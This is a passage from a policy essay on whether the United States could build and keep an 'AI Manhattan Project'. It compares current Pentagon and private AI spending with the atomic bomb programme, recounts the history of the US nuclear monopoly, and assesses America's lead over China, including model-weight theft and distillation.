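The drone swarms that Karp and Zamiska call for have the strongest claim to top priority in American policy. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) requests $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. The total of $74.2 billion is slightly more than the $71.4 billion requested for nuclear forces. Breaking Defense (2026) reported planned spending of nearly $55 billion on one new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group received $225.9 million the year before, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

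These figures overstate the spending on AI. They also cover aircraft, supplies and defences against enemy drones, and the Pentagon's summary does not separate the software from the machines. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion under a broader heading, "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", but this probably overlaps with the drone money, so adding the two would count some spending twice.

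Congress may not fund the full request. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration sought money for drones and AI partly through reconciliation, a special procedure outside the regular spending bills. The House Appropriations Committee called that approach "risky and uncoordinated", and its regular bill gives the autonomous warfare group $1 billion, as MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports. That is less than 2 percent of the planned amount. The Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, but much of that is for purposes other than drones and AI, including $9.4 billion for missile defence.

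### China

Public evidence does not show that China is closer to a Manhattan Project for military AI than the United States is, although its government has more power over its companies than Washington has. Military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy that people cite most often, is a broad effort to make the armed forces and civilian companies and universities share technology with each other. In 2017, Xi Jinping became chair of a new commission to oversee it. The policy covers fields from shipbuilding to space, and it has no known equivalent of Groves or Los Alamos.

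The Chinese state's control is clearest in the chip industry. China's main semiconductor investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third round in 2024, largely from the finance ministry and state banks. The money supports an entire industry over several years, including chips for phones and cars, yet it is less than a quarter of what Amazon alone plans to invest in 2026.

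Much less is known about what the army buys. Anthropic reports that the army uses commercial models, including DeepSeek's, which suggests that it is a customer of private laboratories, much as the Pentagon is. But Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and wants tighter controls on China, so its account calls for some caution. Public tenders can show what the army has asked for, but they leave out classified work and rarely reveal whether a system performed well. No reliable public total exists for the army's spending on AI.

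Computing capacity is easier to estimate, because data centres are visible from space. In *AI data centers*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China as a whole has about 11 percent of the world's AI computing, measured by power, according to Epoch data cited in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. China could probably pool its chips more easily than the United States could, but it would have far fewer of them.

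People who say that America needs a Manhattan Project because China already has one are, for now, relying on suspicion, though a secret Chinese programme may exist.

### What private companies already spend

The wartime project's spending peaked at about 0.4 percent of GDP. A reasonable estimate of 2026 GDP for converting that share into today's money is $32 trillion. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion for 2025, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* implies roughly $33 trillion for fiscal 2027.

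Among private companies, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The total is up to about $740 billion.

| Effort | Amount in or near 2026 | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to 2026 | $128 billion a year | 0.4% |
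| Apollo-era NASA at its peak, scaled to 2026 | $256 billion a year | 0.8% |
| Capital spending of the four companies | up to $740 billion a year | 2.3% |
| US investment in AI infrastructure, early 2026 | about $450 billion a year | 1.4% |
| Pentagon drone and autonomy request | $74 billion | 0.2% |
| Genesis Mission, all pledges so far | $7.5 billion | 0.02% |

The four companies are therefore spending nearly six times as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did. This comparison is somewhat inflated, because some of the money goes abroad or into things like Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 percent is a better measure of AI spending, since it counts only investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking. It is still three and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak. All the pledges to the Genesis Mission, by contrast, equal about four days of the four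 companies' spending.

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, asked what a national project could do if it pooled private computing and spent as heavily as the Manhattan or Apollo programmes. They concluded that by the end of 2027 it could train a model using about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. In one method, they assumed spending at Apollo's share of GDP, $244 billion a year for three years, and calculated that the chips this bought could perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. A second method, which extrapolated Nvidia's sales, gave about 3 × 10²⁹. They thought the United States could supply the 7.4 gigawatts of power required, which is more than New York City uses on average.

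The estimate needs updating because private investment has already passed the state budget it assumed. Putting the current $450 billion a year into the formula in place of $244 billion gives about 2.2 × 10²⁹ operations, almost exactly the headline figure. No government would have to raise extra money to reach it, but somebody would have to persuade or force the owners of most American AI chips to use them for one job.

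The gain over ordinary progress also looks smaller than the two years Berg and Ho suggested. An undated summary by Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, a July 2025 model, as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and puts growth at roughly fivefold a year. If that pace continued, the largest run at the end of 2027 would use about 2.8 × 10²⁸ operations. The national project would be seven times larger, a lead of about 15 months at that growth rate. Even this is probably optimistic for a project that began now, with one year left instead of two and a half. Berg and Ho point out that very large training runs need smaller trials first, and those take time however many chips are available.

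### When the factories already exist

In 1942 nobody owned a plant that could make enough enriched uranium for a bomb, so the government built one. A budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be $128 billion today, about a sixth of what the four companies are spending. A state that wanted to get ahead of them would do better to take control of their data centres than to build its own. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling existing computing would make the largest project four to five times bigger and bring progress forward by about a year, even with little other help. They also expect the government to speed up the supply of power by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first.

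A military AI project would be easier to start than the Manhattan Project was, because the buildings, the chips and many of the engineers are already in place. The main things missing are legal authority and the political will to use it. An administration that still relies on voluntary agreements could therefore change its approach quite quickly in a crisis.

It would be harder to sustain. Customers and investors now pay for the data centres, and Epoch AI projected in June that the capital spending of the four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If the government kept the best models for the armed forces, the companies would lose some of the sales that justify the investment. The state would then have to make up the difference or let construction slow. Covering the whole $740 billion would cost more than two-thirds of the total in the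 Senate committee's defence bill.

The project would also be difficult to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. A government could conceal what it was training, but it would struggle to hide the power stations and cooling plants. The public record cannot show whether a secret American project already exists, because both the January strategy and the June memorandum provide for classified annexes. A small programme would be easy to miss, but one on the scale of the Manhattan Project would probably show up in chip orders and electricity demand.

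Buying shares in the companies would not give the state exclusive control either. Trump said in June that his team would "look into" an ownership stake for the American public, and Buntz reports that officials had already held preliminary talks with AI companies about buying shares. A shareholder's profits depend on selling the models widely, including abroad. A government that wanted to keep the best models to itself would have to give up many of those sales.

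## What did the American atomic monopoly achieve, and how did it end?

The American atomic monopoly, which lasted from July 1945 to August 1949, is the closest any state has come to what Karp and Zamiska propose. The wider history, from 1942 to 1952, also includes the race for the bomb, the alliance that built it, and the Soviet and British tests that followed. This is a single case, and the differences between a bomb and software limit the comparison, but it is the only evidence of how such a project turned out in practice.

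### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive, and it soon controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a heavy-water plant in Norway. Many of the scientists who urged Britain and the United States to act were refugees who knew the German physicists personally. Their fear of a German bomb was reasonable given what they knew in 1939.

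It was also mistaken. In 1942 German army officials concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and the programme shrank to modest research on reactors. Late in 1944 Alsos, an American intelligence unit that followed the Allied armies across Europe, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Heisenberg's last reactor never sustained a chain reaction, which the Americans had managed in Chicago in December 1942.

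Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, resigned when he learned this. Almost nobody followed him. The war against Japan was still going on, and officials had to account for the money they had spent. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the home front for Roosevelt, warned the president that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project produced nothing. General Groves had another reason to continue. He testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge in 1942, long before anyone knew that Germany had dropped out of the race, he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis.

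### Britain's share

Britain was ahead at first. Its project, code-named Tube Alloys, began in 1941 and the American one in 1942, according to the International Churchill Society (2023). A British report of 1941 did much to persuade the Americans that a bomb was feasible. But the British responded coolly when Roosevelt suggested a joint effort, and by early 1943 the Americans were so far ahead that they began to withhold information.

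Churchill got Britain back into the project at Quebec on 19 August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Aschenbrenner's model for an AI alliance, gave each country a veto over the other's use of the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill also promised that their countries would never use it against each other and would share information with third parties only if both agreed. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. In return, Britain let the president alone decide what commercial benefit it could draw from atomic energy after the war. It also accepted that it would learn about the design and operation of the big plants only as far as the committee thought necessary to finish the bomb quickly.

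The agreement worked while the war lasted. Britain gave up its atomic work at home and sent scientists to America, including about two dozen to Los Alamos. In July 1945 its representative on the committee formally consented to using the bomb against Japan. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Hyde Park in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides ended it.

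*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by the department's atomic energy adviser, Arneson, describes how atomic cooperation between the two countries broke down. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a one-page promise of "full and effective cooperation". When Britain asked for help with its own plutonium reactors, Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science. American officials also worried about putting such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium ore, which benefited them, but much less on matters that would benefit Britain.

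Congress then settled the argument with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it, which barred the exchange of secret atomic information with any foreign country. Most members of Congress did not know that the Quebec Agreement existed. The British government did not print the text until 1954, as UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) records. McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that if Congress had seen the agreement, there would have been no act.

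The United States still needed Britain's share of the uranium ore. An interim deal of July 1946 split new ore equally, but Britain had no plants to use its half, so stocks piled up there while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the two governments agreed new terms. According to Arneson, the United States would get most of the ore, the two countries would share information in nine agreed areas, and the Quebec Agreement would lapse. This ended Britain's right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb.

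A small group of British ministers had already decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested it off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. Full cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could also make hydrogen bombs.

Roosevelt and Churchill had planned for joint control, but within three years the United States had sole control. The two leaders had made their promises in secret, and Congress, unaware of them, passed a law that made them impossible to keep. Nobody had to act in bad faith for the plan to fail. An AI alliance based on a private understanding between leaders would have the same weakness, whereas a treaty approved by Congress would be harder to undo by accident. Cutting Britain off also failed to keep down the number of nuclear powers, because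 Penney and his colleagues took home much of what they had learned.

### How the secret got out

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and a communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He joined Tube Alloys in 1941, soon began passing information to Soviet intelligence, and went to America with the British team. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

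Fuchs came to Los Alamos through the alliance with Britain, and British security had cleared him. According to Burr's (2009) edited collection of declassified documents on the first Soviet nuclear test, Soviet spies at the British Embassy also found out how the Americans had detected the explosion. But excluding the British would not have stopped the spying, since at least two Americans at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were also passing secrets to Moscow.

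The first Soviet device may have been very similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, according to Lobner's *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test*. Even so, Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union only a year or two. If that is right, perfect secrecy would have extended the monopoly from four years to five or six. The Soviet Union had its own capable physicists, German specialists it had captured, and an official history of the project that the American government published in August 1945. The most useful information was that a bomb would work, and the United States could not hide that after Hiroshima.

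Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of Roosevelt's science advisers, wrote in September 1944 that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up with the United States in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

American intelligence did much worse. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimates year by year. In October 1946 analysts at the newly formed central intelligence organisation expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953. In July 1948 the CIA's director told Truman, in the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that mid-1950 was a remotely possible date and mid-1953 the most probable one. Analysts issued the same forecast five days before the Soviet test.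 They repeated it on 20 September, three weeks after the test, because nobody had told them what the Air Force had found.

The director later told Congress that the error was only "a few months". That was nearly true of the estimate's earliest possible date, but its most probable date was almost four years too late.

The analysts assumed that a shortage of uranium ore was holding the Soviet programme back. The United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the known high-grade ore outside the Soviet Union and had restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it. Prewar geological surveys also suggested that the Soviet Union had little ore of its own. But by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals.

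There was good evidence against the assumption. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for that much pure calcium was extracting uranium metal from ore, and shipping papers showed it going to a Soviet uranium plant. Analysts calculated that the Soviet Union could be making 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 they noted that this seemed enough for two large plutonium reactors, but they dismissed the idea because they estimated that the Soviet Union had too little ore to supply them.

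The Americans did at least find out quickly that they had been wrong. On 3 September 1949 an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on a filter. The detection network had been working routinely only since that spring, and its 111 earlier alarms had all had natural causes. Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, some senior officials still did not want to believe it. The institute expects no equivalent of those filters to reveal when a rival has built superintelligence. A leader in AI might therefore lose its monopoly without knowing it.

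### Few bombs, and fewer ready to use

The American stockpile was so small that its size was among the government's closest secrets. In April 1947 the head of the new Atomic Energy Commission told Truman how few bombs the country had and that none of them was assembled. The table shows the American figures that the Department of Energy (1993) released after the Cold War. It also shows the higher American figures and the Soviet figures from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, compiled by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives the same higher figures up to 1950.

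| Year | United States, official | United States, higher series | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 640 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 1,005 | 50 |

The United States had few atomic bombs for most of its monopoly. Norris, Cochran and Arkin note that the first bomb designed for mass production went into manufacture only in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test. The stockpile then grew fivefold in three years. American nuclear strength was therefore greatest after the monopoly ended, which makes the monopoly years a poor test of what a state could do with a large arsenal that nobody could match.

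The American lead in thermonuclear weapons was shorter. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months later, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts. The Soviet device was a cruder design, however, and the Soviet Union did not test a true equivalent until November 1955.

### What the monopoly bought

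The bomb's clearest result was Japan's surrender, which came days after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Soviet Union's entry into the war against Japan that same week also influenced Japan's leaders, and historians still argue about which mattered more.

The monopoly achieved little against the Soviet Union. Byrnes, by then secretary of state, hoped that the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with. When he met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London in September 1945, Molotov jokingly asked whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded nothing. Over the next three years Stalin tightened his hold on Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, and in February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia. The Red Army was already in most of these countries or could easily return, and the United States never threatened to use the bomb to force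 it out.

In June 1948 Stalin cut the land routes to West Berlin, when the United States had between 13 and 50 atomic bombs by the official count. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, but these aircraft could not carry atomic weapons. An airlift defeated the blockade by keeping the city supplied for almost a year. The atomic monopoly had failed to deter the blockade, but it may have limited it. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, and Stalin had reason to avoid a war in which only the other side had atomic bombs.

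The same difficulty arises with Western Europe, which the Soviet Union never invaded. American forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and the monopoly let the United States promise to defend its allies without keeping a large army in Europe. But Steury points out that CIA analysts at the time thought a Soviet attack on the West unlikely, and that later research supports their judgment. The record is consistent with the bomb having deterred Stalin, but also with his having had no wish to attack.

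The best evidence that the monopoly restrained Stalin is Burr's claim that the Soviet test emboldened him to support North Korea's invasion of the South, which began ten months later. Stalin had other reasons to change his mind, including the communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea. But if the test did matter, about five Soviet bombs were enough to remove much of the caution that the American arsenal had produced, even though the United States had about 300 by then.

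### The offer to give it up

The United States proposed to end its monopoly by agreement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed, presented a plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic activity, from mines to reactors, and inspect every country. No state could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would hand over its bombs once the system was working.

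Five days later, Andrei Gromyko replied with a Soviet proposal that reversed the order. Every state would first renounce atomic weapons and destroy any it had (only the United States had them), and controls would follow. In December the UN's atomic commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent.

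Each side had a sound objection to the other's plan. The Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories and stop its own work while the United States kept its bombs. If the plan then collapsed, only the Americans would have known how to build more. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and may have been unwilling to accept any plan. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China, in which the winner of the race offers terms to the loser, follows the same sequence as Baruch's plan. The American lead in 1946 was not large enough to make the Soviet Union accept Baruch's terms.

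### Preventive war

Some people wanted to use the lead while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner for nuclear disarmament, argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned it. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

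The government refused for both moral and practical reasons. NSC 68, the policy paper of April 1950 that called for a vast increase in military spending, rejected a surprise attack because Americans would find it repugnant and because it would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. In May 1949, a committee of officers had estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by themselves force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

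So the United States had a monopoly without a decisive strategic advantage. Supporters of the project sometimes cite American restraint in these years as evidence that a democracy can be trusted with overwhelming power. It is some evidence, but American leaders were turning down a war that their own officers expected to be long and bloody. Nobody knows what Truman or a successor would have done with a weapon that could disarm the Soviet Union with few American losses.

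### Do nuclear states get their way?

Political scientists have examined the wider question statistically, and two papers in the same issue of a journal reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied compellent threats, in which one state demands that another change its behaviour and threatens force if it refuses. They found that threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats by other states. They explain this by arguing that nuclear weapons are no use for seizing territory, and that a threat to use them over anything less than survival is hard to believe.

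Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, looked instead at crises between nuclear-armed states. Across 20 crises involving 26 pairs of opponents, he found that the side with more warheads was more likely to win. He reasons that the stronger side expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run a greater risk of one, and the weaker side backs down first.

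The two studies differ partly because they measure different things. A state can win a crisis by keeping what it already has, which would not count as a successful compellent threat. Kroenig compares the sizes of two arsenals, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compare having nuclear weapons with having none. But the disagreement goes beyond definitions, because Sechser and Fuhrmann test arsenal size in the later version of their work and find that a larger arsenal gave no advantage against a nuclear-armed target.

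Each side has also attacked the other's data. In an online reply, Kroenig objected that in 10 of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 29 statistical models, states with nuclear weapons were significantly less likely to succeed. He took this to mean that the dataset was biased towards weak states. The result could also reflect what states choose to demand. If a strong state demands a province and a weak one a border village, both may succeed half the time, although the strong state gains far more.

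Kroenig's result was fragile. His data list each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, and the two entries are not independent because one state's victory is the other's defeat. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, found that his file grouped the entries into 17 clusters instead of 26. When they corrected this and used a method better suited to small samples, the probability of seeing so strong a link between a larger arsenal and victory by chance rose from 0.3 percent to 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent limit. They also questioned some cases, such as France in the 1961 Berlin crisis, when it had no usable warheads. A secure second-strike capability predicted victory more consistently than a larger arsenal did, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

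*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) counts only demands backed by an open or implied nuclear threat, and finds ten since 1945. Only three plausibly succeeded: the American threats to Japan in 1945 and in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Even these are open to dispute. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) re-examines the Cuban and Chinese cases, among others, and concludes that nuclear superiority gave no leverage in them.

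Neither of the 2013 papers directly tests the effect of the American monopoly. Kroenig's main sample excludes it because both sides had to have nuclear weapons. A 2009 study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, which Downes and Glaser summarise, is more relevant. It covers 36 crises with at least one nuclear-armed participant, and finds that a state with nuclear weapons tended to prevail over one without them, but that the advantage shrank or vanished when both had them. That supports the value of exclusive control, but most non-nuclear opponents in such crises were much weaker than the Soviet Union of 1948, and nuclear weapons played no visible part in many of the crises.

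Downes and Glaser offer an explanation that also fits the 1940s. States usually consider the other side's weapons before deciding whether to enter a confrontation. Those that go ahead anyway care a great deal about the outcome or doubt that the other side will act, so threats against them often fail. A nuclear advantage helps most when it comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan. Stalin, however, had learned of the bomb from his spies before Truman told him about it, and he pressed hardest where he judged that the United States would not fight.

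## Could the United States and its allies keep advanced military AI to themselves?

The United States and its allies probably couldn't keep advanced military AI from China for much more than a year, and at present they could do so for less than that. They can hold some of the ingredients for longer, especially the largest data centres and the machines that make advanced chips. Hartung complained that Karp doesn't explain how anyone would keep exclusive control, and dismissed the idea as a dream because China has the resources and talent to compete. That is a fair reply to a promise of permanent control, but a temporary lead might still be worth having, so it matters how quickly each capability would spread.

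### The size of the American lead

Epoch AI combines many tests of general ability into one index, and every model to top it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Government testers get similar results. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In July it judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model about six months older. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

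It is less clear whether the gap is growing. CAISI thought in May that it was, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an index from the firm Artificial Analysis on which the gap had held steady. By late November the best American model scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model 47, partly because Artificial Analysis had added new tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the lag at up to nine months.

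The United States and China look almost level on some measures. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3 percent gap on a benchmark called LiveBench. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a 2.7 percent gap in March on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. But only the difference in points matters on Arena's scale, so the percentage means little. The scores were 1,503 and 1,464, which implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That advantage is real but modest, and converting it into a lead in months requires knowing how fast scores rise.

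President Trump gave the largest figure for America's lead. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, he said America was leading "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people say two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He did not explain the number, and he gave it while arguing against slowing down or sharing technology.

Trump's estimate is less far-fetched if it includes unreleased models. American labs often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, therefore adds two months to the American lead, bringing it to about nine months.

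The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models come out at irregular intervals and rarely have identical scores, so estimating China's lag requires comparing a Chinese model with the American one just above or just below it, or fitting a smooth curve through both sets. An analyst can look back to when American models were as good as Chinese ones are today, or forecast when Chinese models will match today's American ones. The forecast lag could be much longer if China runs short of chips.

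These tests cover coding, mathematics, general knowledge and similar subjects, so they show the lead in the general models that military software draws on. None of them measures how well a model finds targets or plans a campaign, and neither government publishes a comparable score for its classified systems.

### Stealing the weights

Theft would be the fastest way for a rival to catch up. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design that its engineers still had to build, whereas a rival with suitable chips could run stolen model weights immediately.

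AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes RAND researchers' five levels of security. The first keeps out amateur hackers, and the fifth is supposed to withstand the most capable intelligence services, which can assign a thousand people to one target for years. Such a service could recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, or work out a model's design from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

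The fifth level would require the vetting, monitoring and guarded sites that Aschenbrenner wants, as well as computers with no outside connection, hardware from suppliers the project had investigated, and two people's approval for any sensitive action. Some of the necessary defences do not exist yet. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, says there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights.

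Simpler measures can still make theft harder. A model with two trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. An employee with free access could copy that onto a portable drive in about an hour. If data could leave only through a connection limited to one megabyte a second, the same theft would take 23 days, which gives the owner time to notice.

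Nobody has published a measurement of how much such security would slow research. The most obvious drawback is losing researchers. Government background checks can take months or years, and many of the best candidates might never pass, since 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025 were of Chinese origin, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Others would refuse the conditions. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

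Nevo replies that only small groups would have to work under the strictest rules, because most staff never need to read the model's full weights. This would reduce the cost considerably, but it would not keep a project's methods secret, since staff outside those groups would still know how the model worked.

A stolen model also loses value quickly while progress is fast. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker showing a median of 49 days between a leading lab's major releases that year. A thief who stole one model and then lost access would soon be behind again, and would have fewer chips to run the model on. A model that can do most of the work of improving itself would be an exception, because the thief could use it to build the next one.

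Battlefield AI is also harder to guard than a model kept in one building. Armed forces need their software at headquarters, on ships and in allied countries, and every copy is another target.

### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a company copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. American labs object when competitors do it without permission. In testimony to the Senate, the policy researcher Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. ChinaTalk reports that a later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges.

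In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models through distillation on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say they believe the Chinese government probably knew about it. The Chinese embassy in Washington has called such allegations "baseless", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*.

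There is plenty of evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but the agencies were careless with some details. They write that DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI's records show that the model came out on 29 September 2025. They also claim that distillation contributes more than the best available estimate suggests.

That estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk explains the method. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. On past trends, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but IFP estimates that distillation shortens it by about six and a half months. If that is right, perfect defences against distillation would roughly double the lead, but China would still be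 only a little over a year behind. The figure is uncertain because IFP had few experiments to base it on.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be collecting it. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that this has cut the data that copiers obtain by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. These figures come from the companies' own assessments, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. Chinese developers can buy access through resellers known as "transfer stations", some of which also sell their customers' conversations as training data.

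Coding is the hardest ability to hide. When a model writes software, the customer sees the code and most of the steps that produced it, and anyone can run the code to check that it works. Chinese labs can therefore learn from the results without seeing the model's reasoning.

A government project could block distillation by never selling its models. But it would lose the revenue and have to withhold closely related commercial models too.

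In June 2026 the US government briefly barred foreigners from using two new AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order came on 12 June and covered all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says officials acted after reportedly hearing of a way to get past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

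Two weeks later the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Washington can evidently cut off foreign access within a day, but it dropped the restriction in less than three weeks. A permanent version would deprive American labs of foreign employees as well as foreign customers.

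### Shared ideas and open models

No government can stop Chinese scientists from making their own discoveries, but limiting their chips for experiments can slow them down. ChinaTalk doubts that labs with little computing power will find better methods faster than labs with a lot. Still, Chinese researchers have produced important ways to train models cheaply, which American labs then used.

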